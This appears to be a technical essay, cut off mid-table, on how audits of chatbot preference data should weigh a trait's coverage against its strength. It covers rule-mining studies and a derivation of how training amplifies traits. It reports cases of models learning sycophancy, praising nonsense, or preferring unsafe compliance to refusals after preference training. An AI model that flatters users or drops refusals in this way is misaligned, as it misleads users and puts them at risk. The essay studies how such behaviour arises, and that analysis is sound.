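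The second round makes that reading doubtful. Lift tied for third place, while precision came third from last. Lift is precision divided by the base rate, so at least part of precision's poor result must come from differences in base rate between the rules, and a preference audit has no such differences.

The expert's interests may also have changed between the rounds. The first set of rules suggested that a liver enzyme might rise and fall in a three-year cycle, and some rules in the second set supported the idea. A measure called credibility went from 34th place to first. With one expert and 20 interesting rules in total, this jump could also be chance.

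### The same test on eight datasets

In *Evaluating the Correlation Between Objective Rule Interestingness Measures and Real Human Interest*, Carvalho, Freitas and Ebecken (2005) tested fewer measures (11) but used eight datasets, including records of intensive-care patients, university admission exams and census data from three places in Brazil. For each dataset, one person who knew the subject rated nine rules as already known, somewhat interesting or truly new. The researchers then correlated these ratings with each measure's ranking of the rules.

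The table shows results for five measures that have a clear exponent on preference data. The match is the published correlation with its sign reversed, so 1 means the measure ranked the rules as the person did and −1 means it ranked them in the reverse order.

| Measure | ω on preference data | Average rank among the 11 | Average match | Lowest and highest match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | ½ | 4.63 | 0.42 | −0.45, 0.97 |
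| Kappa | 1 | 4.88 | 0.47 | −0.12, 0.94 |
| Leverage | 1 | 5.25 | 0.49 | −0.19, 0.95 |
| Lift | 0 | 5.50 | 0.49 | −0.28, 0.87 |
| Collective strength | 1 | 5.75 | 0.38 | −0.35, 0.94 |

Correlation has the best average rank of the 11 measures, but lift and leverage matched people more closely on average. Their average matches were equal, even though they are at opposite ends of the range of exponents. Only one measure did significantly worse than correlation, and it scores how surprising a rule's conditions are instead of counting cases.

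Lift and leverage did not match the same people's ratings, however. For census data from the city of Londrina, lift had a correlation of 0.61 with the ratings and leverage had −0.19. For data on researchers' publications, lift had −0.28 and leverage 0.49. Nearly every measure matched well on three of the datasets, but only one measure reached 0.6 on each of the other five. Even 0.6 is weak evidence, because a correlation based on nine ratings has to be about 0.67 to be significant at the 5% level.

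Carvalho and colleagues also chose the rules in a way that made it hard to tell the measures apart. They averaged all 11 rankings and showed each person three rules from the top, three from the middle and three from the bottom. Most of the top rules ranked highly on many measures. A test of exponents would need rules that score high on one measure and low on another.

The ratings also rewarded novelty, so even a perfectly accurate rule gets the lowest rating if the person already knew it. Most people who work with chatbots would probably give that rating to Arena's preference for formatting, although formatting accounts for more net votes than any other trait on the Feedback Forensics list. An auditor who wants to know what a dataset rewards still needs to see that preference.

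### Analysts at a supermarket chain

The retail study by Kirchgessner and colleagues most closely matches how people use an audit, because participants browsed whole rankings. Two experienced marketing analysts at Intermarché chose a product or category and one of six measures, each from a different family, and looked through the sorted rules. They didn't know which measure had produced a list, but they could see each rule's support, confidence and recall.

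For rules about which customers buy what, the analysts liked both lift and Fisher's exact test, which is in the same family as chi-square. Lift's family favours rules like "men under 35 in Oise buy soft drinks", which has a confidence of 32% but covers only 0.08% of the category's sales. Fisher's test favours rules like "people under 35 buy baby food", which has a confidence of 9% but covers 38% of sales. The analysts valued confidence more than support, and didn't mind low support if a rule revealed a niche they could use. They considered leverage's list unusable because its rules were so unreliable.

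For rules about products that people buy together, the analysts again began by preferring lift. Rankings that gave coverage more weight were full of products that sell well everywhere, such as Emmental. Adding Emmental to the rule "if vanilla cream, then chocolate cream" raised the confidence from 31% to 32%, and they thought the addition was meaningless.

When the two people could restrict the list to products from the same category, they switched to preferring Fisher's test and leverage. The filter had removed most of the popular but irrelevant products, so high coverage became informative. The same two people therefore preferred an exponent near zero, one half or one, depending on the type of rule and what they had already filtered out.

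In the study where analysts preferred lift, the program had already discarded every rule with fewer than 1,000 cases, or 10,000 in one part of the study. The analysts never saw the rules lift ranks highest when rare items are included, so their preference isn't evidence for ranking traits by strength alone without allowing for noise.

### Do the studies agree?

The studies agree on very little about particular measures. Collective strength was among the best in the hepatitis study, seventh of 11 in the study by Carvalho and colleagues, and the worst of the six for the supermarket analysts. The results differ partly because a measure's behaviour depends on the base rate. In the supermarket data, the measure called accuracy ranked rules much as lift did, because each product is missing from most baskets. On preference data, accuracy would give the same ranking as r × s. The supermarket analysts'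 liking for accuracy is therefore not evidence for using r × s in an audit.

Kirchgessner and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Le and Lo that compared 38 measures on rules about the order of events in Java programs. The software's specification showed which rules were correct, so judging the measures did not depend on taste. The best measures all came from the confidence family, which has an exponent of zero on preference data, and the chi-square family, which has an exponent of one half. Some other measures in the confidence family did poorly.

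The chi-square family's good result is unsurprising, because an exponent of one half ranks traits by strength of evidence, and the task was to separate real patterns from accidental ones. Formatting, refusals and offensiveness on Arena have already been shown to be real patterns, so this test doesn't help an auditor decide which of them matters most.

### Tests on preference data

The tests so far use data with outcomes other than preferences, and there is little evidence from preference data. Movva and colleagues asked three machine-learning researchers from outside their team to rate WIMHF's features. The team took the ten features with the largest standardised coefficients on each of five datasets, and kept the 47 that still predicted preferences significantly when all ten from a dataset were in one regression. Each researcher answered yes or no to whether a feature's description was clear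 and whether someone studying the dataset would want to explore the feature further.

By median rating, all 47 traits were clear and 41 were helpful, including 7 of the 8 from Arena. This is good evidence that the method finds sensible traits, though Movva and colleagues present the ratings only as a basic check.

The finding that 87% of the features were helpful doesn't show whether the exponent was a good choice, because every feature came from a ranking with an exponent of about one half. The researchers rated no features that only a different exponent would have put in the top ten, and none from further down the list. If 87% of those had also been helpful, the ranking would have contributed nothing. The questions were also about each feature by itself, so someone who thinks refusals are worth exploring would presumably say so whether refusals ranked first or tenth.

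Movva and colleagues also compared the features with the written reasons that some annotators in Community Alignment gave for preferring a response. A language model checked 5,000 of these explanations against the four features active in each comparison, and 60% matched at least one. When it used four random inactive features instead, 33% matched at least one.

Counting how often annotators mention each trait does not give a neutral ranking for testing which exponent comes closest. A trait that separates twice as many pairs has twice as many chances of a mention, so a raw count favours common traits. The number of matches per feature varied widely, from 32 to 866. Dividing by the number of comparisons where the trait applies removes that advantage, but the result is then something like a measure of strength. The researcher would therefore have to choose how much coverage counts before running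 the test.

There seems to be no published test that holds the trait votes fixed, changes only the exponent and compares how useful the resulting lists are to an auditor. The case for a middle exponent therefore rests mostly on classifiers, where the task was different and the differences were modest. The case against relying on r × s alone is a little stronger because the supermarket analysts' first impressions also support it, although they changed their minds in favor of leverage once they had a filter.

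Such a test would be fairly easy to run with existing data. On Arena, the top five traits at an exponent of zero and the top five at one do not overlap, so practitioners could compare the two lists without knowing how either was made. They would need a specific task, such as choosing which comparisons to relabel before training or predicting how a model's behaviour will change. The best balance might well differ between these two tasks, as it did for the analysts when they moved from customers to products.

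## Which balance predicts what a model learns?

Someone who audits a dataset before training on it usually wants to know how the chatbot's behaviour will change. Part of the answer can be derived mathematically, and it includes both ends of the usual range for the coverage exponent. How common a trait already is matters a great deal if developers train lightly, but how strongly people prefer it matters much more if they train hard.

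### From choices to behaviour

When developers train a chatbot to earn more reward, they usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, because a chatbot that chases reward freely can drift into strange text that happens to score well. For each prompt, training tries to maximise

average reward − β × KL

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(new probability / starting probability) over the new model's responses. It is zero if the probabilities have not changed. β sets the size of the penalty on this divergence, so a larger β means weaker training.

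To find the best possible model, set the derivative with respect to each response's probability to zero while keeping the total at 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the short proof. The result is

new probability of a response ∝ starting probability × e^(R/β)

where R is the response's reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut that trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same optimum in theory.

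### The effect on a single trait

Suppose a trait adds δ to the reward of every response that shows it, independently of everything else about the response. Let p be the share of the starting model's responses that show the trait. Training then multiplies the probability of those responses by an extra factor of e^(δ/β). All other effects of the reward are the same on average in both groups and cancel out, so the new share p′ satisfies

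p′ / (1 − p′) = p / (1 − p) × e^(δ/β)

The factor depends on δ and β but not on p, so two traits with the same δ have their odds multiplied by the same amount, however common they are. The change in the share itself does depend on p. When δ/β is small, it is approximately

p′ − p ≈ p(1 − p) × δ/β

The term p(1 − p) is largest when half the responses show the trait and close to zero when almost none or almost all do.

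Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if two responses differ only in the trait and annotators choose the one that shows it with probability a, then δ = ln(a / (1 − a)). An agreement of 0.87 gives δ = 1.90 for offensiveness on Arena, and an agreement of 0.62 gives δ = 0.49 for structured formatting. For the table, we assume that the starting model is offensive in 0.3% of its responses and uses structured formatting in 50%.

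| Penalty (β) | Offensive responses (0.3% at the start) | Formatted responses (50% at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.36% | 51% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 73% |
| 0.25 | 86% | 88% |

At β = 10, formatting gains about 20 times as many percentage points as offensiveness. Offensiveness gains more points than formatting when β is below about 0.39, and is also more common when β is below about 0.24. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* describes the general pattern, in which the ideal distribution itself concentrates on a narrow set of responses under common settings such as a weak penalty.

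The right exponent also depends on how the auditor measures change. Even at β = 10, offensive responses become 21% more frequent in relative terms, compared with 2.4% for formatted ones. A safety team that tracks relative increases would want to rank traits by strength even when training is light.

At β = 1, formatting ends up at exactly 62%, the rate at which annotators prefer it. With stronger training, the chatbot becomes more one-sided than the annotators. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) found this kind of amplification in language models trained on mixtures of opinions. On questions that the training data covered, the models' preferences became more lopsided than the mixture. The sequence of training methods affected the amplification more than the choice of model did, and sequences ending in DPO were among those that amplified most.

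### Frequency in the model and coverage in the dataset

The share p describes the chatbot that developers are about to train, while coverage describes the dataset. The two are directly related only if the chatbot wrote the dataset's responses. Two responses drawn independently from it differ on a yes-or-no trait with probability 2p(1 − p), so r = 2p(1 − p). Since δ is about 2s for traits of modest strength, the effect of weak training becomes

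p′ − p ≈ r × s / β

This is coverage-weighted strength divided by β. The default score in Feedback Forensics is therefore a reasonable forecast of how many percentage points a trait will gain from light training on the model's own responses. Under strong training, the forecast would be wrong, because the log odds change by about 2s/β regardless of coverage.

Arena doesn't meet the condition, because its comparisons pair many different models. If one model always uses headings and the other never does, the coverage of headings is 100%, but p(1 − p) is zero for both models, so the formula predicts no change in either. Conversely, a trait may be rare in an old dataset but common in the new chatbot that trains on it.

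A developer can measure p by sampling responses from the chatbot, which requires no annotators. But the formula applies to each prompt separately, so an average over all prompts can be misleading. Suppose 5% of prompts are harmful, and the chatbot refuses 90% of those and nothing else. Refusals have an agreement of 0.125 on Arena, so training at β = 1 would cut the refusal rate on harmful prompts from 90% to 56%. The overall refusal rate would only fall from 4.5% to 2.8%, which looks minor. At β = 0.25, the rate on harmful prompts would fall to 0.4%.

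### What the calculation assumes

The most doubtful assumption is that the reward model has learned the right δ from a few examples. Strong training magnifies any error in δ. With only 70 comparisons, the strength of offensiveness on Arena could be anywhere between 0.55 and 0.86, which at β = 0.25 implies that between 30% and 99% of responses would end up offensive. The equivalent range for formatting is 86% to 89%.

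More votes would narrow the range, but they can't remove a bias that annotators share. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that stressful working conditions could push many annotators' choices in the same direction, and that a reward model would learn this shift as if it were a real preference. They offer this as a hypothesis to test.

A reward model can also exaggerate a common trait. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that the reward models and language-model judges it tested preferred structured responses 89.5% of the time, compared with 62% for Arena's visitors. The data and test pairs differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but δ could be much larger than an auditor would calculate from agreement.

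The trait also has to add the same reward in every response. Some reward models work roughly this way. The one in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each active feature by a fixed weight and adds the results. In ordinary reward models, a trait's effect can vary with the prompt and the rest of the response.

For a chatbot to learn a trait, the prompts have to allow the trait and the chatbot has to produce it during training. Questions about tax law, for example, will rarely get an offensive answer. If training samples five responses per prompt, a trait with a frequency of 0.3% will appear for only about 1.5% of prompts. Training can't reward a trait that never appears, so the chatbot may never learn it even if δ is large.

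The formula describes the optimum, which real training rarely reaches. Developers often set β to 0.1 or lower. At 0.1, the formula predicts that almost every response would be offensive. This does not happen, because training stops early and other rewards push against offensiveness. The values of β in the table are therefore better read as overall amounts of training than as settings a developer would choose.

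### Repeated rounds

Developers often train in several rounds and measure the penalty from the latest model instead of the original one. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) analyses this for image generators, but the algebra is the same for text. If each round reaches its optimum and the reward model stays fixed, the effects multiply, so four rounds at β = 1 are equivalent to one round at β = 0.25. Offensive responses in the example would rise from 0.3% to 2% after the first round, then to 12%, 47% and 86%. Someone who checked after the first round could conclude that the trait was too rare to matter.

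*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) found that repeated DPO could amplify a trait when each cycle continued from the previous cycle's model, but not when each cycle restarted from the initial model. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses, typically did not amplify traits.

### When the reward varies

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a more general result without assuming that a trait adds a constant reward. In the notation used here, it is

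p′ − p = p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of e^(R/β) among the starting model's responses that show the trait, m₀ is the average among those that don't, and Z is the average over all of them. (The paper uses β for the inverse of the penalty, so its large β means strong training.)

Under weak training, a trait becomes more common if responses that show it have a higher average reward than those that don't. Under strong training, the exponential gives most of the weight to the highest rewards, so a few responses with very high rewards can reverse this result. Suppose every response without the trait has a reward of 0, while 95% of responses with the trait get −1 and 5% get 3, for an average of −0.8. The trait becomes rarer at β = 10 (weak training) but more common at β = 1 (strong training).

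In the same analysis, only comparisons between a response with the trait and one without it can create a gap in average reward. Given unlimited data and a reward model that fits the preferences exactly, the gap depends only on how those comparisons turn out, so coverage has no effect on the learned reward. In this ideal case, how common the trait is matters only in the next stage, through p(1 − p).

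Agreement can still give the wrong sign, because the gap depends on the average log-odds of winning. Suppose a trait wins 60% of the time in nine tenths of its comparisons and 1% of the time in the rest. Its overall agreement is 0.54, so its strength is slightly positive, but its average log-odds are −0.09. Light training would therefore make the trait rarer, because the near-certain losses outweigh the more frequent narrow wins.

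Shapira and colleagues tested their prediction about direction on factual questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then had a chatbot write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of responses to choose from grew, agreement rose on the prompts where agreeing responses had scored higher and fell on the others.

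This is good evidence that the reward gap predicts the direction of change. It doesn't help in choosing a coverage exponent, because the researchers never varied how often the trait appeared in the preference data.

### How many examples a reward model needs

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, did vary this. They removed comparisons containing bold text or lists from UltraFeedback, a dataset of GPT-4 preferences. They then added a small number of artificial comparisons between a response with the formatting and the same response without it. The formatted version always won, so the trait had a strength of 1 within these additions.

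They trained reward models on different mixtures and tested each model on 200 new pairs that differed only in formatting. An unbiased model would choose the formatted version about half the time.

| Added comparisons, as a share of the data | Chooses lists | Chooses bold text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61% |
| 0.35% | 74% | 66% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88% |
| 1.40% | 79.5% | Not tested |

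If the percentages refer to the 71,600 comparisons in the original selection, 0.14% is about 100 comparisons. Those were enough to turn indifference to lists into a clear preference for them. The coverage-weighted strength of lists in that mixture is only 0.0014, less than a hundredth of the score for formatting on Arena. An auditor who ranked traits by that score would almost certainly have overlooked lists.

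We can also estimate a coverage exponent from these results by treating the rise in the log-odds of choosing the formatted version as the learned reward. For lists, ten times as many examples multiplied this rise by only 1.5, which implies an exponent of about 0.17. For bold text, five times as many examples multiplied it by about 12, which implies an exponent of about 1.5. These estimates are rough because each win rate has a margin of error of about five to seven percentage points. Still, the difference suggests that a reward model may need more examples for some traits than others before coverage stops mattering.

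This study is the most direct evidence for giving strength more weight than coverage, at least for the reward model. But the added pairs were unusually easy to learn from, because they differed in only one visible feature and always had the same winner. Offensiveness has the same coverage on Arena as the 0.70% mixture, but it is harder to recognise, wins only 87% of the time, and appears in pairs whose responses also differ in many other ways.

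Zhang and colleagues also used the reward models to train chatbots. With DPO at β = 0.1, all four reward models they tried, including the one without added comparisons, made a Llama chatbot use more bold text and lists. When they trained in several rounds on fresh responses, the first round, on 20,000 prompts, increased formatting about as much as a single DPO run on all 60,000, and later rounds increased it further. PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, also increased formatting more than the single DPO run.

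The first chatbot already used both kinds of formatting often, so this stage doesn't test whether a trait the chatbot rarely shows would spread. But it illustrates why coverage can be a poor substitute for frequency, since lists were rare in the reward model's training data and common in the chatbot's responses.

### Reversing the votes on refusals

To test the effect of one trait, Movva and colleagues trained a small reward model on Arena votes, then repeated the training with the votes reversed in up to 1,000 comparisons. They chose the comparisons where WIMHF's refusal feature was most active. Typically, one response had correctly refused a harmful request, and the visitor had preferred the other, which complied.

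On the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, guessing would score 25%. The model trained on the original votes scored 8.9%, and reversing 1,000 votes raised the score to 46.2%. Movva and colleagues found no significant change in areas such as mathematics and following instructions.

A score far below chance means that the model had learned to prefer unsafe responses and applied this preference to new prompts. Yet refusals have a coverage-weighted strength of only about −0.05 in WIMHF's figures, compared with 0.09 for Markdown formatting. The result gives some support to weighting by strength, but this support is limited because the refusal feature applies to 16% of comparisons and isn't very rare. Nobody reversed 1,000 votes on formatting for comparison, and the safety questions measure the effect only where refusals are relevant.

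The reversed votes also moved 16 of 30 chatbots by at least 50 points on the leaderboard's scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Movva and colleagues didn't train a chatbot with the corrected reward model. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* comes closer to that test. During DPO, the chatbot OLMo 2 7B began to comply with harmful requests it had refused before. Goodfire used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to find the comparisons responsible. Removing them and retraining reduced the behaviour significantly. This confirms that specific comparisons can weaken a chatbot's safety training, but it doesn't separate the effect of their number from that of their consistency.

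### The sycophancy rollback and the goblins

OpenAI's two cases are harder to use as evidence. In the sycophancy case, OpenAI believes that the reward based on users' ratings, combined with several other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The formula can represent this if δ is a weighted sum over several signals. Suppose the main signal gives agreeable answers a δ of −0.5 and user ratings give them +1.5. If ratings have a weight of 20%, the total is −0.1 and training makes agreeable answers rarer. At 40%, the total is +0.3 and they become more common. An audit of the ratings would find the same preference at either weight, so it could not predict the direction of the change without information about the other signal. OpenAI published neither the coverage nor the strength of agreeableness in its feedback, so the case provides no evidence about how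 to weight the two.

The goblin case is more informative because the trait was rare. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. We calculate from OpenAI's published shares that responses with the "Nerdy" personality mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did. The trait's score would have been tiny if weighted by coverage across all ChatGPT responses, yet users and staff noticed the habit.

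OpenAI found that as mentions increased during training with the Nerdy prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. Multiplying the odds of a rare trait would produce this pattern if the same reward applied to every prompt, but OpenAI applied the reward only with the Nerdy prompt. The formula treats each prompt separately, so it would predict no change without that prompt. A neural network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a habit can spread from one to another. Reusing the model's responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning may then have reinforced the habit.

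This is some evidence that a consistent reward can matter more than coverage. But the 76.2% is the share of datasets in which the reward favoured these words, so we can't convert it into an agreement or a δ. The reward also came from a signal OpenAI designed, not from people comparing responses.

### Forecasts from the data alone

A few researchers have tried to predict the effects of DPO before running it. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* passes a preference dataset through a model with interpretable internal features and uses those features to forecast which behaviours will increase. Goodfire, which sells the tool, reports that its forecasts account for 90% of the variation in what models learn (R² = 0.9).

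One of its examples shows how a narrow preference can disappear in an average. After DPO on Dolci, a dataset of about 260,000 comparisons, overall sycophancy was roughly unchanged, but the chatbot began praising users who wrote pseudo-profound nonsense about physics, where it had previously replied neutrally. The average fairly describes what most users would see. Strength within those prompts is more useful for catching the new behaviour, provided that someone thinks to look there.

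Goodfire also planted goblins in some training responses as a test, and the resulting chatbot mentioned goblins in about half of its responses, including in unrelated contexts. Goodfire doesn't state in its public account how many comparisons contained goblins, so we can't tell from the experiment how much coverage the effect required.

*Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* provides some evidence for the opposite weighting. It predicts how DPO will change a chatbot's values by measuring how the model's internal activity differs between the two responses in each comparison. If the method averages these differences over the dataset, a value that distinguishes the responses in few pairs adds little to the prediction, much as in r × s. The predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.74. However, most of the change came from the chatbot refusing less often, so the method may have predicted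 one common trait well instead of weighing many traits correctly.

All these forecasts rely on the assumption that a behaviour comes from the examples that show it, which isn't always true. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes attempts to stop a model from telling users that their feelings are valid. Fewer than 0.2% of the training documents contained the relevant words, but removing the 10% that various methods identified as most responsible didn't reduce how often the model said it. These were supervised fine-tuning examples, but if preference training works the same way, a chatbot could pick up a trait from comparisons where the trait doesn't apply, and no weighting of coverage and strength would predict it.

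## What is lost when an audit gives a single ranking?

A single ranking can hide sharp disagreements between datasets, as it did for offensiveness in the comparison of Arena, MultiPref and PRISM. Findeis and colleagues sorted the 40 traits by the gap between each trait's highest and lowest scores across the three datasets, once using strength and once using coverage-weighted strength. The four traits with the widest gaps in strength all rank much lower in the coverage-weighted list.

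| The response that… | Arena | MultiPref | PRISM | Place by gap in strength | Place by gap in coverage-weighted strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| includes inappropriate language | +0.70 | −0.75 | −0.47 | 1st | 37th |
| is more offensive | +0.74 | −0.70 | −0.43 | 2nd | 35th |
| refuses to answer | −0.75 | +0.18 | −0.33 | 3rd | 18th |
| suggests illegal activities | +0.41 | −0.41 | −0.22 | 4th | 38th |
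| is more concise | −0.20 | −0.44 | −0.29 | 34th | 1st |
| is more verbose | +0.16 | +0.35 | +0.27 | 38th | 2nd |

The three middle columns give strengths. The more offensive response wins 87% of the time in Arena and loses 85% of the time in MultiPref. Chance can't explain this reversal, since the two strengths differ by 1.44 and the margin of error is at most about ±0.2 in each dataset. The coverage-weighted scores, however, all round to 0.01 or −0.01.

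The refusing response wins one time in eight in Arena but 59% of the time in MultiPref, yet the coverage-weighted scores for refusal, −0.05 and 0.01, differ by only 0.06. The scores for conciseness differ by up to 0.20, even though all three groups of annotators dislike concise answers. Part of the disagreement over refusals may come from the prompts. MultiPref takes some of its prompts from data that Anthropic collected to train helpful and harmless models, where refusing is sometimes the right answer.

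The weighting also affects how people describe the results. Findeis and colleagues note that Arena's annotations do not actively encourage less harmful responses, which fits a coverage-weighted score of −0.02. But the strength is −0.33, so when one response is less harmful, it loses about two times in three. It would be more accurate to say that the annotations discourage less harmful responses.

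Movva and colleagues compared five datasets by win-rate change, which doesn't count coverage, and found several reversals. For example, flippant jokes help a response on Arena and Reddit but hurt it in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset. They warn that developers often mix such datasets for training, where conflicting preferences may cancel out. If a mixture took equal numbers of offensive pairs from Arena and MultiPref, the strength of offensiveness would be 0.02. Developers could not have learned of this conflict from the paper's own chart, which leaves out features with a prevalence below 5%. With 10,000 comparisons per dataset, that cut-off requires about 500 cases, many more than are needed to detect a gap of 1.44.

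### The case for one default score

Findeis and colleagues made the weighted score their default because they think widely relevant traits are more informative to many users than rare ones like offensiveness. They also argue that zero coverage and zero agreement beyond chance are similar, because in both cases the trait gives no information about the annotators' choices. The toolkit offers the other metrics too, so the default only affects what people see first. A fixed default also makes it harder to pick a metric just because it makes a dataset look good.

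The defence works well for describing a dataset. A reader who will see only five traits should learn about formatting before offensiveness, because formatting helps predict far more of the choices. But the result reflects how the data were collected as well as what annotators wanted. Movva and colleagues point out that annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instructions. PRISM's creators sampled answers from 21 models, and the responses differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's creators asked one model for four answers with diverse values, and the responses differ more in subject matter.

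The defence is weak when the audit is meant to find hazards. *Efficient Mining of High Confidence Association Rules without Support Thresholds* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 1999) describes a way to find rules that always hold, however rare they are, such as an unusual combination of factors that has always caused some disease. A developer looking for unsafe preferences similarly needs to find rare ones. None of the five traits with the highest coverage-weighted strength on Arena concerns safety, while Movva and colleagues judged three of the five features with the largest win-rate changes to be potentially unsafe.

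A single ranking can hide why a trait scored zero. Politeness has a strength of about zero over some 4,200 Arena comparisons, which is good evidence that visitors were indifferent to it. If the responses being compared never differ in a trait, that trait also scores zero, but the data contain no evidence about whether visitors would prefer it.

Weighting by coverage does not distort comparisons between groups of annotators if they all judged the same pairs. Experts, non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo all labelled the same 10,000 pairs in MultiPref, and the toolkit reuses one set of trait votes for all of them, so coverage is the same for each group. Verbosity scores 0.30 and 0.32 for two samples of expert votes, 0.37 for both non-expert samples and 0.38 for GPT-4-Turbo. Dividing by coverage would not change that order. Arena and PRISM, however, have different prompts and models, so comparing their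 weighted scores mixes those differences with differences in preference.

When an auditor is choosing which labels to fix, higher coverage also means more work. Checking every comparison in which the responses differ in offensiveness requires reading 70 comparisons, while doing the same for formatting requires reading 7,082. Offensive responses have 52 more wins than losses, or 0.74 per comparison read, while formatted ones have 1,700 more, or 0.24 per comparison read. These ratios are the traits' strengths, so an auditor with limited time should start from strength, then consider how much a wrong label matters.

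### Coverage and strength on one chart

An auditor can avoid choosing an exponent by plotting coverage on the horizontal axis and strength, with its interval, on the vertical axis. On a linear scale, the 14 Arena traits with coverage below 10% would crowd into the left tenth of the chart. A logarithmic scale gives each doubling of coverage the same space.

If both axes are logarithmic, the chart contains the ranking for every exponent. Taking logarithms of the score gives

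ln(r^ω × s) = ω × ln r + ln s

so traits with equal scores lie on a straight line with a slope of −ω. (Here s is the size of the strength, and colour can show its direction.) A reader can hold a ruler at that slope and slide it down from the top right, and it will meet the traits in order of their scores. At a slope of −0.49, for example, it meets refusals and formatting together, because the two tie at an exponent of 0.49.

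The drawback of reporting frequency and strength separately is that readers have to weigh the two numbers themselves. Kirchgessner and colleagues make a similar complaint about the original rule-mining method, saying it isn't natural to use two separate values and guess the right threshold for each. A logarithmic axis also can't show a strength of zero, so the chart omits traits people are indifferent to, and the auditor has to list them separately.

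A chart doesn't prevent selective reporting either, because someone has to decide which points to label and which to discuss first. Tables have the same problem. The Feedback Forensics web app, for example, lets users choose both the metric and the sort order, so two people could publish very different top-five lists from the same data.

### The Pareto frontier

An auditor can also shorten the list without choosing an exponent. One trait **dominates** another if it is at least as high on both axes and higher on at least one. The **Pareto frontier** is the set of traits that no other trait dominates.

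Roberto Bayardo and Rakesh Agrawal proved in 1999 that, for rules with the same outcome, the frontier for support and confidence contains the best rule under many common measures, such as lift, conviction, the Laplace estimate and Piatetsky-Shapiro's leverage. This is because none of these measures falls when support or confidence rises and the other stays the same. For any rule off the frontier, some rule on it has at least as much of both, and so scores at least as high.

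The same argument applies to coverage and strength, because r^ω × s never falls as either one rises. The top trait for any exponent of zero or more is therefore on the frontier. Conversely, *Multi-objective optimization* (2022) explains that each item on a frontier is the best under at least one scoring function that never falls when an item improves, though that function may not have the form r^ω × s. Factual correctness, for example, does not come first among the five Arena traits for any exponent, but it does if an auditor requires 20% coverage and then sorts by strength.

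Since the proof assumes a single outcome, liked and disliked traits need separate frontiers. The table shows both frontiers for Arena, using the published figures for all 40 traits.

| The response that… | Coverage | Strength, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Liked** | | |
| is more offensive | 0.7% | +0.74 (0.59 to 0.90) |
| uses more humour | 5% | +0.38 (0.30 to 0.46) |
| is more factually correct | 30% | +0.35 (0.32 to 0.38) |
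| has more structured formatting | 71% | +0.24 (0.22 to 0.26) |
| is more verbose | 96% | +0.16 (0.14 to 0.18) |
| **Disliked** | | |
| refuses to answer | 7% | −0.75 (−0.80 to −0.70) |
| has a more avoidant tone | 11% | −0.66 (−0.70 to −0.62) |
| is more concise | 47% | −0.20 (−0.23 to −0.17) |
| uses more personal pronouns | 48% | −0.03 (−0.06 to 0.00) |

This short list is good in some ways, since it includes both offensiveness and formatting without ranking one above the other. But it includes personal pronouns, which visitors hardly care about, only because their coverage is one percentage point higher than that of conciseness. Humour would drop out if its true strength were just below that of factual correctness, which is well within the margin of error. Rounding in the published figures also leaves four more traits in doubt, including "suggests illegal activities".

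Small choices by the auditor can matter as much as noise. If we ignored direction and drew one frontier, refusals would dominate offensiveness, because 0.75 is slightly more than 0.74. A company that didn't want to mention offensiveness could drop it this way and still describe its method accurately.

The frontier also guarantees a place only to the trait that ranks first under each measure. "Makes more confident statements" ranks fifth among liked traits by coverage-weighted strength, but the frontier omits it because formatting dominates it.

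*Multi-objective optimization* lists two further drawbacks of the frontier: users can't control how many items they get, and everyone gets the same ones. *Preference Elicitation in Prioritized Skyline Queries* (2010) notes that the frontier can grow exponentially with the number of axes, and proposes letting users declare some axes more important than others. With only two axes, giving strength priority would just sort the traits by strength and use coverage to break ties.

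*Towards a semantic and statistical selection of association rules* (2013) compares rules on any number of measures at once. Adding lift or leverage to a preference audit would change nothing, because both depend only on coverage and agreement. A new measure is useful only if it adds information, such as how much harm a trait can do.

### Weighting traits by what is at stake

Shops have long had reason to look beyond how often products sell, since some products earn more than others. *A Survey of Utility-Oriented Pattern Mining* (Gan, Lin and colleagues, 2018) describes methods that give each product a value per unit, such as its profit or risk. The utility of a product in one receipt is the quantity bought times this value. These methods add up the utility of each combination of products over all receipts and keep the combinations above a minimum that the user sets, so a rare combination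 can be kept if it is valuable enough.

The natural quantity for preference data is net votes, or wins minus losses. An auditor can multiply each trait's net votes by a weight, h, for the harm that one misplaced vote does. The score is then h × r × s multiplied by the size of the dataset, where r is how often the trait applies and s is how strongly people prefer it.

This also shows what a coverage exponent below one does. We can rewrite the score as

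r^ω × s = (r × s) × r^(ω − 1)

The last factor weights each net vote and depends only on how rare the trait is. The table compares these hidden weights with the weight each trait would need to match formatting, whose weight is 1.

| The response that… | Net votes (either direction) | Weight needed to match formatting | Hidden weight at ω = ½ | Hidden weight at ω = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
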